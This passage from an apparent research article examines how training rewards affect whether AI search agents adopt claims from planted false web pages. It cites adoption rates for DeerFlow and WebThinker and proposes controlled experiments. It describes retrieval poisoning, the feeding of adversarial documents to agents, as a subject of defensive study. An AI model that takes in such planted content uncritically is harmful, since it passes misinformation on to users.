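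The training data make the claim more plausible than it would be for Search-R1. Zheng and colleagues sampled ten answers to each candidate question without search and discarded the question if any was right, so the model could earn little reward by answering from memory. Live search results also contain real disagreements, so comparing sources could sometimes improve the answer. But the researchers removed time-sensitive questions, which would have rewarded attention to dates, and planted no false pages. As with Search-R1, the reward didn't discourage unnecessary searches.

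Moonshot AI's reward does discourage needless steps. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that takes an average of 23 reasoning steps per task. If a run of $T$ steps ends in a right answer with reward $r$, step $i$ receives

$$r_i = r\,\gamma^{\,T-i}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, chosen here for illustration, the first step of a successful 10-step run receives 0.63 of the reward. Five more steps of checking reduce that to 0.49. Training should therefore make checks that never improve an answer rarer, so any that remain afterward probably helped at least sometimes.

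Moonshot AI presents the agent's new abilities as "two highlights", again without counts. ThakiCloud's company blog post *Complete Analysis of Moonshot AI Kimi-Researcher* identifies them as resolving contradictions between sources and running extra searches on questions that seemed simple.

Such examples show that an agent can cross-check, but not how often it does so or whether cross-checking leads it to reject false pages. *LiteResearcher* (2026) includes four additional example runs, but all of them end in correct answers, so a reader can't tell how often the same habits led the agent to a wrong one. It would be better to sample runs at random from before and after training, then count how often a second search could have contradicted the first answer and how often the agent changed its answer when one did.

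### How developers address source quality in 2026

Some developers instruct their agents to consider source quality. *SearchSwarm* (2026) tells its agent to prefer reputable institutions, peer-reviewed research, official documentation and high-quality journalism, and to note when sources disagree. This advice is reasonable, but the most successful false documents in the study by Zhu and colleagues imitated these kinds of source.

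*MetaResearcher* (2026) adds adversarial information to the simulated web on which its agent trains, much as SelectBench added false text to prepared search results. The reward covers correctness, efficiency, the quality of reflection and the diversity of behavior. The system also introduces new kinds of tasks and divides the work among several specialized models, so attributing an improvement to the adversarial information would require a test that removes only that information. WebFilter addressed source choice without planted falsehoods, by rewarding the model for restricting its searches.

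Other developers acknowledge that the problem is unsolved. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) trains agents to recognize when they lack evidence, but warns that capable agents may amplify misinformation when the evidence is wrong. It recommends transparent sourcing and restricted document collections, neither of which training alone can guarantee. Huang and colleagues, who trained SOAR mainly on Wikipedia, leave malicious misinformation and conflicting web sources to future research.

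### Isolating the effect of the reward

Trials of finished agents can't show which training rewards make a model more likely to believe misleading pages. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini differ in their training data and methods, and perhaps in size, so the 72-point gap between them with the same fixed search could have several causes. In the same test, two versions of Qwen3, each with 235 billion parameters, had failure rates of 78.7% and 43.3%. Size can't explain that difference, but the training data and the rewards may both have changed between versions.

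The surrounding software matters as well. With Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 76% of reports and WebThinker in 55%, although the model was the same. Most of this difference arose because WebThinker retrieved a planted document for fewer tasks. Zhu and colleagues separate the two factors:

$$\text{adoption} = \text{share of tasks with a false document retrieved} \times \text{adoption once retrieved}.$$

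For DeerFlow this is 0.94 × 0.81 = 0.76, and for WebThinker 0.72 × 0.76 = 0.55.

To hold these factors fixed, researchers could train two copies of one starting model on the same questions for the same number of steps, changing only the reward. They would then test the starting model and both copies with the same software, saved search results and false pages. If the two copies differed consistently over several training runs, the reward would be the likely cause. Comparing the starting model with only one trained copy would be simpler, but it would not separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the questions and the search practice.

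The comparison should also report retrieval and adoption separately, because training can change how much an agent searches. Suppose the starting model finds the false page in 60% of tasks and adopts its claim in 70% of those, so it fails in 42% of all tasks. After training, it finds the page in 95% of tasks and adopts the claim in 50% of those, so it fails in 47.5%. The overall failure rate has risen even though the agent is less likely to adopt the claim when it finds the page.

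Each test also needs a version in which the surprising page is true. With 100 tasks, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so detecting a modest effect would take several hundred tasks.

Much of the material for a first test is already public. Dong and colleagues have published their code and test cases, and Zheng and colleagues have released DeepResearcher, which was trained from the publicly available Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Running DeepResearcher and its starting model on the same false pages would show whether training on live search made this agent harder to mislead. Training a second copy with a different reward could then show how much the reward contributed.
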